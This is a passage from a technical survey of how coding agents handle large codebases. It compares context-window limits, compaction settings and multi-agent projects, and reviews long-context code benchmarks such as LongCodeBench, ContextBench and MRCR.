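| Whole input in the window | 24% | 20% |
| Summary agent | 58% | 50% |
| Recursive language model | 62% | 56% |
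| The same, without calls to other models | 58% | 66% |

The low scores in the first row are no better than guessing among four answers, partly because some inputs were too long for the window. With 50 questions, each counts for two percentage points, so GPT-5's lead over the summary agent is only two questions. Qwen3-Coder did better when it could not call other models. On code, most of the benefit seems to come from letting the model search the input with a program, which coding agents also do. The recursive calls helped more on other tasks, where the model had to judge the meaning of almost every line.

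The test also only involved answering questions. It didn't cover editing files, which requires an agent to keep track of its own changes and run the resulting code.

### Where coding products set their limits

The makers of coding agents could let a conversation grow until the window is full. By default, they now stop much earlier.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has the same name as the company's much older code model. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, accepted about a million tokens, but Codex gave it a default window of 272,000. Users could use an experimental setting to raise the window to a million, along with the point at which compaction starts. Requests above 272,000 tokens then counted double against their usage limits, so cost was evidently one reason for the smaller default.

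On models with a million-token window, Claude Code used to start compaction at about 967,000 tokens, according to Unblocked. Version 2.1.334, released on December 1, 2026, lowered the default to about 400,000 on many of these models. oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.334* (2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing the change in stages and that users can set a different value. At 10 to 25 tokens per line, 400,000 tokens hold 16,000 to 40,000 lines of code, minus the space taken by instructions and tool output.

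Anthropic gives economy as the reason. *Claude Code Auto Compact Across 15 Agents* (Raja, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation: "Your later requests are smaller when compaction runs sooner." The agent resends its history to the model at each step, so a shorter history saves tokens each time. Quality may be a second reason. Shihipar's guide had estimated that context rot starts at around 300,000 to 400,000 tokens on the million-token model, with large differences between tasks.

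In a developer's blog post, *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right*, Spletzer (2026) describes trying to stay under 200,000 tokens and treating the rest of a million-token window as reserve space for an occasional huge log file or long investigation.

A limit can also be too low. Raja runs about 15 agents, some of which coordinate projects while others write code in short sessions. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the coding agents compacted their history a median of 4.8 times an hour. Raja raised their limit to 400,000 and kept 200,000 for the agents that coordinate several projects. A week-long trial of starting a new session for each task, instead of continuing from a summary, brought no proven savings, partly because a new session has to read its files again.

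### Software larger than the window

The best-documented demonstration is a C compiler that agents wrote at Anthropic. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it at the same time for two weeks. They wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust, or 1 million to 2.5 million tokens. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor.

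No agent saw the whole compiler, and none directed the others. Each ran in an endless loop of sessions. It began each session with an empty window, read the project's notes and looked for the most obvious problem to solve. To claim a task, an agent wrote a file into a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. Carlini also adapted the tests to the models' windows by having them print only a few lines and write the details to log files. The logs put the word `ERROR` and the cause on the same line so that a simple search would find both.

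This worked well while hundreds of independent tests were failing, since every agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, a single large task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so the agents could again work on different bugs.

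Two other projects from early 2026 changed existing software. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reports that agents built by the company behind the code editor Cursor moved the editor's interface from the web framework Solid to another, React, in more than three weeks. In an earlier design, the agents all had the same status and used locks to avoid conflicts, but 20 of them achieved only about as much as two or three. The company then divided them into planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without considering the rest.

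The web browser project Ladybird was more cautious. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026), its founder, Andreas Kling, describes using Claude Code and Codex to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. He decided what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small requests.

| | C compiler | Cursor's interface | Ladybird's JavaScript engine |
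|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | about 100,000 new | 266,000 added, 193,000 removed | about 25,000 new |
| Agents | 16 in parallel | planners and workers, number not given | two products, directed by one programmer |
| Cost | just under $20,000 | not given | not given |
| Tests | about 99% passed on most compiler test suites | testing had only begun | no regressions in 52,898 standard tests and 12,461 of the project's own |
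| Known defects | needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on PCs; unreliable assembler and linker; slow output | not given | code still resembles the C++ original |

The compiler and Cursor's interface are better evidence of how agents handle large projects, because both involved more code than a million-token window is likely to hold. Ladybird's 25,000 lines come to between 250,000 and 625,000 tokens, which could have fit in one window. Ladybird tells us more about quality, because the old and new versions had to produce identical output and Kling could compare them directly.

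All three demonstrations also had an unusual advantage, which was that their results could be checked automatically. A compiler can be tested against large public test suites and an established compiler, and a translation can be compared with the original program. An ordinary company's software often has none of these, and its tests may cover only part of what it does. The demonstrations therefore show that agents can build and change software larger than their window when such automatic checks are available.

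### Duplicated code and distant breakage

The main objection to reading in stages is that an agent can't take account of code it never opened. It may write a function that already exists elsewhere under a different name. It may also change a function without knowing that distant code depends on the old behaviour. Supporters of long windows cite cases like these, such as the function with forty callers.

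Carlini's compiler had both problems. The agents often rewrote existing functions, so Carlini assigned one agent solely to find and merge duplicates. Towards the end, new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked before. Carlini added automatic checks that ran the tests on every change, which helped but did not eliminate the problem. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

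Defenders can reply that the two faults need different remedies. For breakage, the agent doesn't need to have read the distant code if something alerts it in time. In the shop, a failing test led the agent to the sales report. Similarly, if a method's name or parameters change, a Java compiler reports an error at every call that no longer fits. A graph of the project can list a method's callers before the agent changes it.

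How well this works depends on the tests that already exist. Without a test for the sales report, the fix to `gross` would have compiled and the invoices would have been right, but the report would have been wrong. Asking the agent to write more tests may not help much. Rombaut cites an experiment in which telling agents to write tests, or not to, changed the share of problems they solved by at most 2.6 percentage points. An agent that doesn't know about the report is also unlikely to test it.

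Duplication is harder to catch, because a duplicate usually passes every test. An agent that needs to round a tax amount might search for `roundTax`, find nothing and write a new method, although `Money` already has one called `toCents`. Human programmers make the same mistake. A search by meaning might find `toCents`, and a note that names the shared method would prevent the duplication. A second copy does no harm until someone changes only one of the two. The checkout and the invoice could have come to disagree this way.

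Splitting work among subagents also risks inconsistent decisions. If one subagent repairs the invoices and another the sales report, each may choose a sensible rounding rule and pass its own tests, but the two results may still disagree. *Context Engineering*, an online guide, summarises a warning from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, that subagents should avoid making decisions because these can conflict. Using subagents for research fits this advice, since they report what the code does and the main agent decides what to change. The parallel compiler agents fit it less well, since each had to make design decisions with only the notes, the tests and the files it had opened.

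## Whether models use everything in a full window

A longer window helps only if the model uses the code in it. One reason to select code with a search tool or an agent is the claim that surplus code makes the model perform worse. Anthropic sells models with million-token windows, but it warns in its documentation of context rot, the loss of accuracy as the input grows, and adds that its models' good scores on long-context tests depend on what is in the window. Researchers have been measuring context rot on code since 2024, and its size depends heavily on the task.

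### Finding, combining and reasoning

The easiest way to use a long input is to find one item in it. Suppose someone asks which tax rate the online shop applies in Malta. Somewhere in the window is this line:

```java
case MT: return new BigDecimal("0.18");
```

A model that finds the line has the answer. Tests of this kind go by the name "needle in a haystack".

Combining several items is harder. How long can a payment wait for the bank before the shop gives up?

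```java
// shop/config/Limits.java
public static final int RETRIES = 3;

// shop/billing/PaymentClient.java
int attempts = 1 + Limits.RETRIES;

// shop/billing/BankConnection.java
static final int TIMEOUT_SECONDS = 20;
```

The answer is 80 seconds, four attempts of 20 seconds each. A model that misses one of the three lines will probably still give a number, but it will be wrong.

For other questions, no line or set of lines states the answer, and the model has to work out what the code does when it runs. Suppose the prices on an invoice change places whenever somebody opens the sales report first:

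```java
// shop/orders/Order.java
public List<Money> prices() { return prices; }

// shop/reports/SalesReport.java
List<Money> sorted = order.prices();
sorted.sort(Money.BY_AMOUNT);
```

The method `prices()` returns the order's own list, not a copy, so sorting it in the report rearranges the list stored in the order. A model can miss this even with both passages in its window. Most tests mix the three abilities, so when a score falls with length, we can't tell which one failed.

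### RepoQA and LongCodeBench

*RepoQA* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can find a function in a long stretch of code when a keyword search cannot. It used ten functions from each of 50 popular repositories in five programming languages. GPT-4 Turbo described what each function does without naming it or its variables. The model under test received the description along with 16,000 tokens of code and had to repeat the matching function. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first among 33 models at 90.6%. Those models are long out of date, and 16,000 tokens is less than 2% of a current window.

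One side result is less dated. Liu and colleagues replaced all comments in the code with comments containing only line numbers, keeping the length the same. GPT-4 Turbo improved from 76.4% to 92.6%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 90.0% to 54.2%, often because it continued the line numbering instead of answering the question. The content of the surplus text therefore made a large difference even at a constant length.

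*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known figures on longer code. Both parts of the benchmark are built from GitHub discussions and bug reports about Python projects, with inputs from 32,000 to a million tokens.

The first part has 443 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contains the whole repository, with files in alphabetical order, followed by a question with four possible answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions from the discussions. Rando and colleagues found that 64% of the questions it first wrote needed only general programming knowledge, so they dropped every question that GPT-4 could answer without the code.

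The second part has 600 bugs, 100 at each length, and the model has to write a patch that passes the project's tests. The prompt always contains the files that the original programmers changed, so the model never fails because a necessary file is missing. Random files from the same repository fill the rest of the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers or repaired bugs for some of the ten models, rounded to whole numbers.

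| Part and model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 70 | 72 | 67 | – | – |
| Questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 71 | 72 | 68 | 68 | 70 |
| Questions, GPT-4.1 | 73 | 74 | 78 | 72 | 79 | 80 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 14B | 62 | 66 | 69 | 63 | 70 | 40 |
| Repairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Repairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
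| Repairs, GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When answering questions, most models did about as well with a million tokens as with 32,000, with the exception of Qwen2.5. On repairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got worse with each increase in length, while Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady up to 256,000 tokens and then lost more than two thirds of its score. The same model can therefore handle a long input on one task and fail on another. GPT-4.1's repair scores stayed flat, but they can't show how length affects it, because it could hardly repair anything even at 32,000 tokens.

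Several things besides length contribute to the fall from 29% to 3%, which other researchers have often repeated as a measure of context rot. Each column uses different bugs, from 12 repositories at the short end and seven at the long end, and they may not be equally hard. The last step, from 15% to 3%, is especially doubtful because part of the code may never have reached the model. At 62 files of about 4,200 tokens each, those prompts averaged around 260,000 tokens. Rando and colleagues list a window of 256,000 for the model, while Anthropic's documentation gives only 200,000 even for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

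The models also had to write the patch in one go, with file names and line numbers, and could not run anything. Some failures are probably mistakes in the patch format.

More text does not always seem to make results worse. When Rando and colleagues split the questions at each length by average file size, Gemini 2 Flash did better on projects with longer files at five of the six lengths, once by almost 40 points. The researchers had expected the reverse. Perhaps a project with fewer, larger files keeps related code together, so the model has less to gather from distant parts of the text.

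### LoCoBench

In *LoCoBench*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce tried to cover more kinds of work. They had language models generate 1,000 projects in ten programming languages, and made eight tasks from each project, including bug investigation, refactoring across files and security analysis. The resulting 8,000 tasks range from 10,000 to a million tokens.

Scores fell as tasks went from easy to expert. Most models did poorly on bug investigation and work spread over several sessions, and better on integration testing and questions about architecture. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was ahead on the measures of how well a model uses a long input.

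LoCoBench is weaker evidence about length than its size suggests. Easy tasks have up to 100,000 tokens and expert tasks have at least 500,000, so difficulty and length rise together by design. The average project has 14,559 lines, or 150,000 to 360,000 tokens at the rates used earlier, and only the largest can come near a million. The overall score combines 17 measures, including "innovation" and "elegance". The group of measures that includes compiling and passing tests makes up 30% of the score, and the use of long context makes up 10%.

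### What a different answer format reveals

In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues at IBM (2026) asked whether good answers on LongCodeBench reflect an understanding of the code. They kept the Python questions and added others on Java and on COBOL, an old language that many banks and public agencies still use.

They first shuffled the four options, in case models favoured certain positions. They report that this lowered scores substantially, but their figures show no substantial drop. On the Python questions, GPT-4o scored two to four points lower than Rando and colleagues had measured, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B scored one to nine points higher. Rando and colleagues had already put the right answer in a random position, so shuffling again could reveal little about position bias.

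Removing the answer options had a much larger effect. The models then had to write an answer, which another model compared with the correct one. With 32,000 tokens of Python, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 80.5% to 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77.0% to 53.1%.

Guessing explains part of the gap. If Gemini could answer 53.1% of the questions without options and guessed the rest among four, it would score about 65%. The other 12 points must have come either from the options, which let a model rule out poor answers or recognise a phrase from the code, or from a strict judge marking the open-ended answers. Programmers who ask about a project seldom supply four candidate answers, so the lower figures are closer to real use.

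Multiple-choice options can also hide a drop in accuracy as the input gets longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98.4% of the questions on the US government's Medicare pricing software correctly with 32,000 tokens of COBOL and 94.0% with 512,000. Without options, its score fell from 62.3% to 32.0%. The longer inputs had different questions, but if those questions had been much harder, the multiple-choice score would probably have dropped further too.

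The Java questions avoid this problem because all 114 are the same at every length. With options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.1% at both 32,000 and a million tokens. Without options, it lost about ten points over that range, from 64.0% to 53.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost fewer than three. With options, Llama 3.3 70B fell much further, from 89.5% at 32,000 tokens to 65.8% at 128,000.

When the questions were held constant, a good long-context model of 2025 lost far less performance than the headline figure from LongCodeBench suggests. But the Java code came from Elasticsearch, Kafka and two other very popular projects, cut off at the chosen length. Only a tiny part of Elasticsearch fits in 32,000 tokens, so models that answered well at that length must often have relied on what they had learned in training, and a long input doesn't impair that knowledge.

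### Separating length from retrieval

A model can score lower on longer inputs because it no longer finds the relevant code, or because the length makes it reason worse even about code it has found. One experiment by Maharaj and colleagues helps distinguish these causes. For each Java question, they inserted the snippet containing the answer at the start, middle or end of unrelated code. A snippet at the end should be easiest to find, because the model has just read it. If length itself makes reasoning worse, accuracy should fall there too.

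Three models took the test at all three lengths: Llama 3.1 405B, Granite-4-8B and Qwen3-30B. Their average scores without options were as follows.

| Position of the snippet | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| Middle | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| End | 66% | 61% | 64% |

With four times as much code, the models lost on average about ten points when the snippet was at the start and only two when it was at the end. Most of the loss in this experiment therefore came from distance. But the models varied widely. The small Granite model lost 18 points with the snippet at the start, while Qwen3 lost about four in either position.

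The test stops at 128,000 tokens, and its filler is unrelated code, which may itself distract a model. A stricter version would use blank filler to remove that distraction. Answering each question also requires only one snippet, but fixing a bug can require five files, which cannot all come last in the window.

### Why accuracy falls

One proposed cause follows from the attention formula. The weights a token gives to all earlier tokens add up to one, so more tokens compete for the same total. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points above all the others, which score the same. With n tokens, its weight is:

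weight = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

The relevant token receives 84% of the attention among 4,096 tokens but 2% among a million, even though the token and the query are the same. To get back to 84%, the gap between its attention score and the other tokens' scores would have to grow from 10 to about 15.5.

Dilution makes retrieval harder but isn't a hard limit, because a model can learn to make larger gaps, and one of its many attention heads and layers may succeed where another fails. Sparse attention should also help. If a layer keeps only 2,048 tokens and the relevant one is among them, the same gap of 10 gives it a weight of 91%. That figure is optimistic, because the other 2,047 tokens were kept for their high scores and will take more of the weight than average tokens would.

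The position of the relevant code is a second cause. Earlier work on long texts found that models neglect the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Maharaj and colleagues mostly found instead that models used the end best. With 64,000 tokens of context and no answer options, Granite-4-8B correctly answered 28 of 45 COBOL questions when the snippet came last and seven when it came first. RepoCoder, the search tool described earlier, puts the most similar piece of code last, which suits such a model. If someone pastes in a whole repository in alphabetical order, the file names determine where the relevant code appears.

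Training data also contains few long texts, and even fewer in which distant parts depend on each other. Rando and colleagues ran into the same scarcity when they built their benchmark, because large repositories are comparatively rare on GitHub. Their 50 questions at a million tokens come from only nine repositories.

The COBOL results fit this explanation, since models have probably seen much less COBOL than Java. At 128,000 tokens, moving the snippet from the end to the start lowered Llama 3.1 405B's score by 11 points in Java and 20 in COBOL. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but it suggests that how well a model uses distant text depends partly on how familiar the material is.

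The last cause is distraction. Maharaj and colleagues tested it by planting an irrelevant snippet in the input, and described the models as brittle, though their figures show a milder effect. With the snippet in 128,000 tokens of Java, Llama 3.1 405B scored 76 to 78% with options and 49 to 54% without, compared with 76% and 47% on ordinary Java inputs of that length. Granite-4-8B did score lower with the snippet when it had no options, at 39 to 47% compared with 52%.

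This was an easy kind of distraction, because the planted snippets had nothing in common with the correct answer. Real projects are full of code that resembles the correct answer. A shop's software may have a `net` method for prices, another for weights and a third left over in an old version of the pricing class. If a model picks the wrong one, the result still looks plausible, so nothing prompts the model to keep searching. In LongCodeBench's repair tasks, the filler came from the same repository as the bug, so it shared names and coding conventions with the code the model had to change. That may be one reason performance fell so much further on repairs than on questions about planted snippets.

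### Scores of the 2026 models

None of these code studies includes a model released in 2026. For newer models, the scores at 256,000 tokens and above come from two general tests, MRCR and GraphWalks.

In MRCR, the model receives a very long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about a particular animal. The model must then reproduce one of the replies, for example the fifth. The test usually has eight of these replies. It therefore measures whether a model can find a passage among similar ones. The equivalent in code would be picking the right one of eight similar methods.

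The table lists scores at or near a million tokens, in order of release.

| Developer | MRCR v2, eight needles |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 36.6%; GPT-5.5: 74.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8%; GPT-6 Astra: 96.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 18.5%; Claude Opus 4.6: 76 to 78%; Claude Opus 4.7: 32.2% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 24.5%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: about 26% |

OpenAI published the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The older figures come from three secondary sources: *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* and the website CodingFleet. OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra cover inputs from 512,000 to a million tokens, so a given score is slightly easier to reach than it would be if every input were a million tokens long.

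GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The software developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the long-standing problems with full windows. But Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as the previous version, so a team that relies on a full window has to check each new release.

GraphWalks tests whether a model can combine information from many parts of its prompt. The prompt lists the links of a large network, and the model has to name every point reachable from a given point in a certain number of steps (the "BFS" tasks) or every point that links directly to a given one (the "Parents" tasks). In a codebase, the first is like finding everything a function calls, directly or through other functions, and the second is like finding all its callers. The score, F1, penalises both missing and wrong items. If a function has 40 callers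 and a model lists 38 of them plus two wrong ones, its F1 is 95%.

Agentpedia, a website about coding agents, republishes the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CodingFleet lists older models.

| Model | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1M | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 40 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 45.4 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
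| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the current version in November. GPT-6.2 Astra has likewise replaced GPT-6 Astra. The scores above are from June and September, so the models now on sale may do better.

Models have overcome the drops in performance seen in 2025 to very different degrees. The best model has almost closed the gap at finding one item among similar ones. Models have also become much better within months at combining information, but Mythos 5 still lost about 12 points on the BFS tasks between 256,000 and a million tokens. LongCodeBench's scores for repairing a bug from a full window cover only models up to 2025. Current models probably do better, since GPT-6 Astra completes 74.1% of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, a test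 of software engineering. But models take that test as agents, opening files as they need them, so it doesn't show how well they do with the whole repository in the window.

Good MRCR scores also don't guarantee good work on code, as Subquadratic found while training its June model. The high RULER score of its later model, SubQ Savant, doesn't guarantee it either.

### Stated and usable windows

The stated window is the number in the documentation. To compare it with the usable window, one needs a rule for when a model still works well. A simple one is that it keeps at least 90% of the score it had at the shortest length listed. Applied to the figures above, this gives:

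| Model and test | Stated window | Keeps 90% of its score up to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, code repair | 200,000 | 32,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code repair | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code questions | 1 million | 1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MRCR | 1 million | 512,000 |
| Claude Mythos 5, GraphWalks BFS | 1 million | 256,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, MRCR | 1 million | 1 million |

The stated windows are rounded, and in several rows the true limit lies between the length shown and the next one tested. A different threshold would also change some of these limits. For example, Mythos 5 narrowly misses the current threshold at a million tokens, where it keeps 87% of its score.

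People who favour selection can point to the rows with 256,000 tokens or less. On the harder tasks, a million-token model has at times been reliable only in the first quarter of its window. The early compaction limits in coding agents are consistent with this, though Anthropic says it set its own because of cost. Even GPT-6 Astra, which scored near-perfectly, came with a new feature in OpenAI's Codex that lets it keep notes and search earlier context windows.

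Supporters of long windows point to the improvement from the top of the table to the bottom. They argue that context rot reflects how developers trained particular models, and that it recedes as they train better ones. MRCR scores rose from 18.5% to 96.3% in about a year. Aider's advice against adding every file may need revising, since it dates from a time when models lost a third of their repairs between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

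Both readings are partly right, because the usable share of the window depends on the task as much as on the model. That share can also mislead. According to *Long Context Benchmarks*, GPT-5.2 looked almost perfect on this kind of test, but its window ended at 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 had a million-token window, which made the decline beyond 256,000 tokens visible. The usable share fell, but a programmer with 200,000 tokens of code may have lost nothing. For a given project, the length at which accuracy starts to fall matters more than the usable share.

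Some coding tasks also fail if the model misses anything. Suppose a model has a 2.5% chance of overlooking each caller of the earlier function with forty callers, which is about the shortfall of Mythos 5 on the Parents tasks. If the misses are independent, it will find all forty in 36% of attempts. In the other attempts, at least one call breaks unless a compiler or a test catches the miss. A code graph can list the callers, but the model still has to read at least the forty calls and enough of the surrounding code to know what to change.

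## How much of a project a task needs, and whether that part can be found

The limits of a full window matter less if a task needs only a small part of the project and a search tool or agent can find that part. Researchers have studied this by counting how often code refers to other files, and by marking the code that real fixes depend on and checking how much of it agents find.

### Calls that leave the file

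Karmakar and colleagues used their 400 Java projects to count where method calls lead.

| Location of the called method | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Same file | 20% |
| Same package, another file | 12% |
| Another package in the project | 28% |
| Outside library | 40% |

Four in five calls are therefore non-local. Class context includes the targets of a third of the calls that stay inside the project. Package context would fit in today's windows for most projects, but it includes the targets of only slightly more than half of these calls.

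These shares measure how widely the needed code is scattered, not how much of it there is. The call to `gross` in the invoicing example needed only a few lines, though they were in another package.

Karmakar and colleagues then tested whether information from other methods helps a model complete a call. They hid the name of one called method in each of 100,000 methods and trained four models to predict the exact name, using 80,000 methods for training, 5,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing. In one version, the models received only the method containing the gap. In the other, they also received the names of methods one step away in the project's call graph, its record of which methods call which. The table shows accuracy without and with these names, and the relative gain.

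| Model | Same file | Same package | Another package | Outside library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.2 → 15.9% (+56%) | 11.2 → 15.4% (+37%) | 14.4 → 18.1% (+26%) | 29.6 → 33.6% (+14%) |
| CodeBERTa | 17.1 → 28.4% (+66%) | 25.5 → 36.2% (+42%) | 27.8 → 37.0% (+33%) | 52.4 → 60.6% (+16%) |
| CodeBERT | 13.7 → 18.7% (+36%) | 14.4 → 17.6% (+22%) | 18.2 → 20.9% (+15%) | 37.6 → 39.7% (+6%) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 14.2 → 18.8% (+32%) | 14.7 → 17.6% (+20%) | 18.4 → 20.9% (+14%) | 37.9 → 39.8% (+5%) |

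All four models did best on library calls, probably because the same library names appear in many projects. The extra names helped with every type of call and in projects of every size. They raised CodeBERTa's accuracy by 7 points in projects with up to 20 classes and by 9 to 11 points in larger ones.

The paper's text ranks calls within the same file second in accuracy, but its table shows them last for every model without the extra names. The low ranking is less surprising given that the models received only a single method, not its whole file, so they couldn't see other methods in that file either. The experiment therefore doesn't compare class context with project context.

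It also makes the task easier than real completion. A method's list of callees would normally include the hidden name, so unless the researchers removed it, the model may only have had to pick the right name from a list. A real tool doesn't have that list while the programmer is still writing the call. The experiment shows that the small models of 2022 lacked project information and could use a little of it. It doesn't show how often current models would get these calls right, because they can read the whole file and search for the definition. The shares of calls depend on the code, not the model, so they are still useful, at least for Java projects like these.

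### The size of gold context

Most programming tasks involve more than one call. For these, researchers use gold context, the parts of a project that people or tests have identified as necessary for a task. *ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides gold context for 1,136 bug reports and feature requests from 66 projects in eight programming languages.

Experienced developers started from the finished fix and marked the code that the changed lines depended on, such as the functions they call, the classes they inherit from and the data they receive. This took about 40 minutes per task. The researchers then gave GPT-5 only the marked code and had it write five patches. If at least one passed the project's tests, the marked code counted as sufficient, and a second developer removed anything that looked unnecessary. If none passed, two more developers tried in turn, and all three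 agreed on a final version. Some of those versions may still be incomplete.

The gold context averages 460 lines in four files, or 4,600 to 11,500 tokens at 10 to 25 tokens per line. It is smallest for Python, at 225 lines per task, and largest for C, at 916. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) gives an average of 438,000 lines for the projects in SWE-bench, a widely used test built from real issues in Python software. The gold context for the average Python task in *ContextBench* is about 0.05% of that length.

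These averages are probably higher than everyday tasks need, because the researchers preferred issues that few agents had solved and fixes spread over many files. But they also removed large-scale renaming, which touches more files than almost any other change, and this lowers the averages. The gold context depends little on which correct fix it is derived from. For 82 tasks with more than one correct patch, the gold contexts derived from the different patches overlapped by 95%.

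Many fixes change only one file. In SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 issues, only 71 of the original fixes changed more than one. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) used 70 of those 71 issues to test how much code a model needs once it knows where to edit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write each fix without running any code.

| Code in the window | Average tokens | Issues fixed |
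|---|---|---|
| Complete files that the original fix changed | 25,426 | 19 of 70 |
| Only the parts that it changed | 6,876 | 25 of 70 |
| Those parts, plus signatures from the rest of the files | 8,629 | 23 of 70 |

The differences are too small to show that less code is better. When Sam-Bodden repeated the second test with identical input, six of the 70 outcomes changed. The shorter versions also showed the model which parts to edit. Still, including the rest of the file had no visible benefit.

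The short context had to be actual code. In a separate test on 15 classes, the model correctly answered 27 of 45 questions about their behaviour from the source code, but only 4 from written summaries and 6 from signatures with comments.

### How much agents find

*ContextBench* also measures whether agents find the marked code. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the files and lines it had used. The table gives the results for four models in the same simple agent, which searches and reads with ordinary shell commands.

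| Model | Gold files listed | Gold lines listed | Share of listed lines that are gold | Gold code opened but not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 61% | 30% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 59% | 37% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 31% | 53% | 43% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% | 40% | 49% | 44% |

The best of these models listed only about 60% of the necessary lines, and well over half of what it listed was not needed. The last column shows the share of gold code that an agent had opened but left out of its final list. *ContextBench* treats this as code the agent read but did not use. That may overstate how much went unused, because a model can use a function without listing it.

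Lack of space in the context window does not explain these results. Multiplying the average number of reading steps by the lines read per step gives about 700 lines per task for GPT-5, 430 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fewer for the other two. Each total is at most 18,000 tokens, including some code the agent had already read. The agents read roughly as many lines as the task required, but many of those lines were the wrong ones.

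More elaborate search tools helped little. When GPT-5 ran in four other agents, including one that uses a code graph, the share of gold files it found rose to 73% at best, and it always found a smaller share of the gold lines than it did in the simple agent.

In one failure, an agent had to fix a bug that made Django, a Python web framework, ignore a time-zone setting for several databases. The agent searched for the name of a function that only MySQL uses, which led it to the MySQL code. It repaired only that code, although it had seen the directories for SQLite and Oracle and had reproduced the bug with SQLite. Another agent had to change how Django reports error E028 and never opened the file that produces it. A text search for `E028` would probably have found that file.

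Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, tested the search for files separately from the repair. Their 345 questions with a known answer come from development records of 25 projects and are of four kinds:

- which tests belong to a code change
- which other files a reviewer's comment concerns
- which source file caused a test to fail
- which other files an edit affects

The relevant files had a median length of 515 lines. For the first three kinds of question, the researchers also marked the relevant lines, typically 27 per file, or about 5%. On these questions, OpenAI's Codex agent opened none of the relevant files in 27% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29% with GPT-5.5. A simpler agent with GPT-5.4-mini opened none in 35%. All of these models are older than GPT-6, so current agents may do better.

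Prepared indexes failed on different questions from Codex. The embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B placed a relevant file among its first 20 results for 79% of the questions. In 17% of all cases it found a relevant file when Codex with GPT-5.4 found none, and in 10% only Codex found one. Both missed in only 10 or 11%. For failed tests, a repository map modelled on Aider's did best, with a relevant file among the first 20 in 90% of cases. The error message often names the test file, and the map's links can lead from there to the faulty code.

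Agents also sometimes stop searching too early. In a trial with 45 questions, Codex made an average of 3.7 tool calls when it started with no files, and opened a relevant file in 51% of cases. When Qin and Xie first gave it random irrelevant files, it made an average of 8.5 calls and opened a relevant file in 73% of cases. Each question was run only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it seems that agents could find some of the code they miss by searching longer.

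### When no file in the project is relevant

Qin and Xie added 50 issues whose solution lay outside the project. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed on Windows with Python 3.13.0. The pytest report included a detailed error message, but the fault was in Python itself, so reading all of pytest would not have revealed the faulty line.

A search tool should return nothing in such a case. Qin and Xie let three tools do so whenever their best match scored below a threshold. One correctly returned nothing for 94% of these issues, but it also rejected 62% of the questions that did have an answer in the project. All three did worse overall than if they had always returned something. The tools had less trouble with 32 control questions that Qin and Xie paired with the wrong project. A simple word-matching tool rejected all of those, but with the same settings it rejected only a third of the real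 issues.

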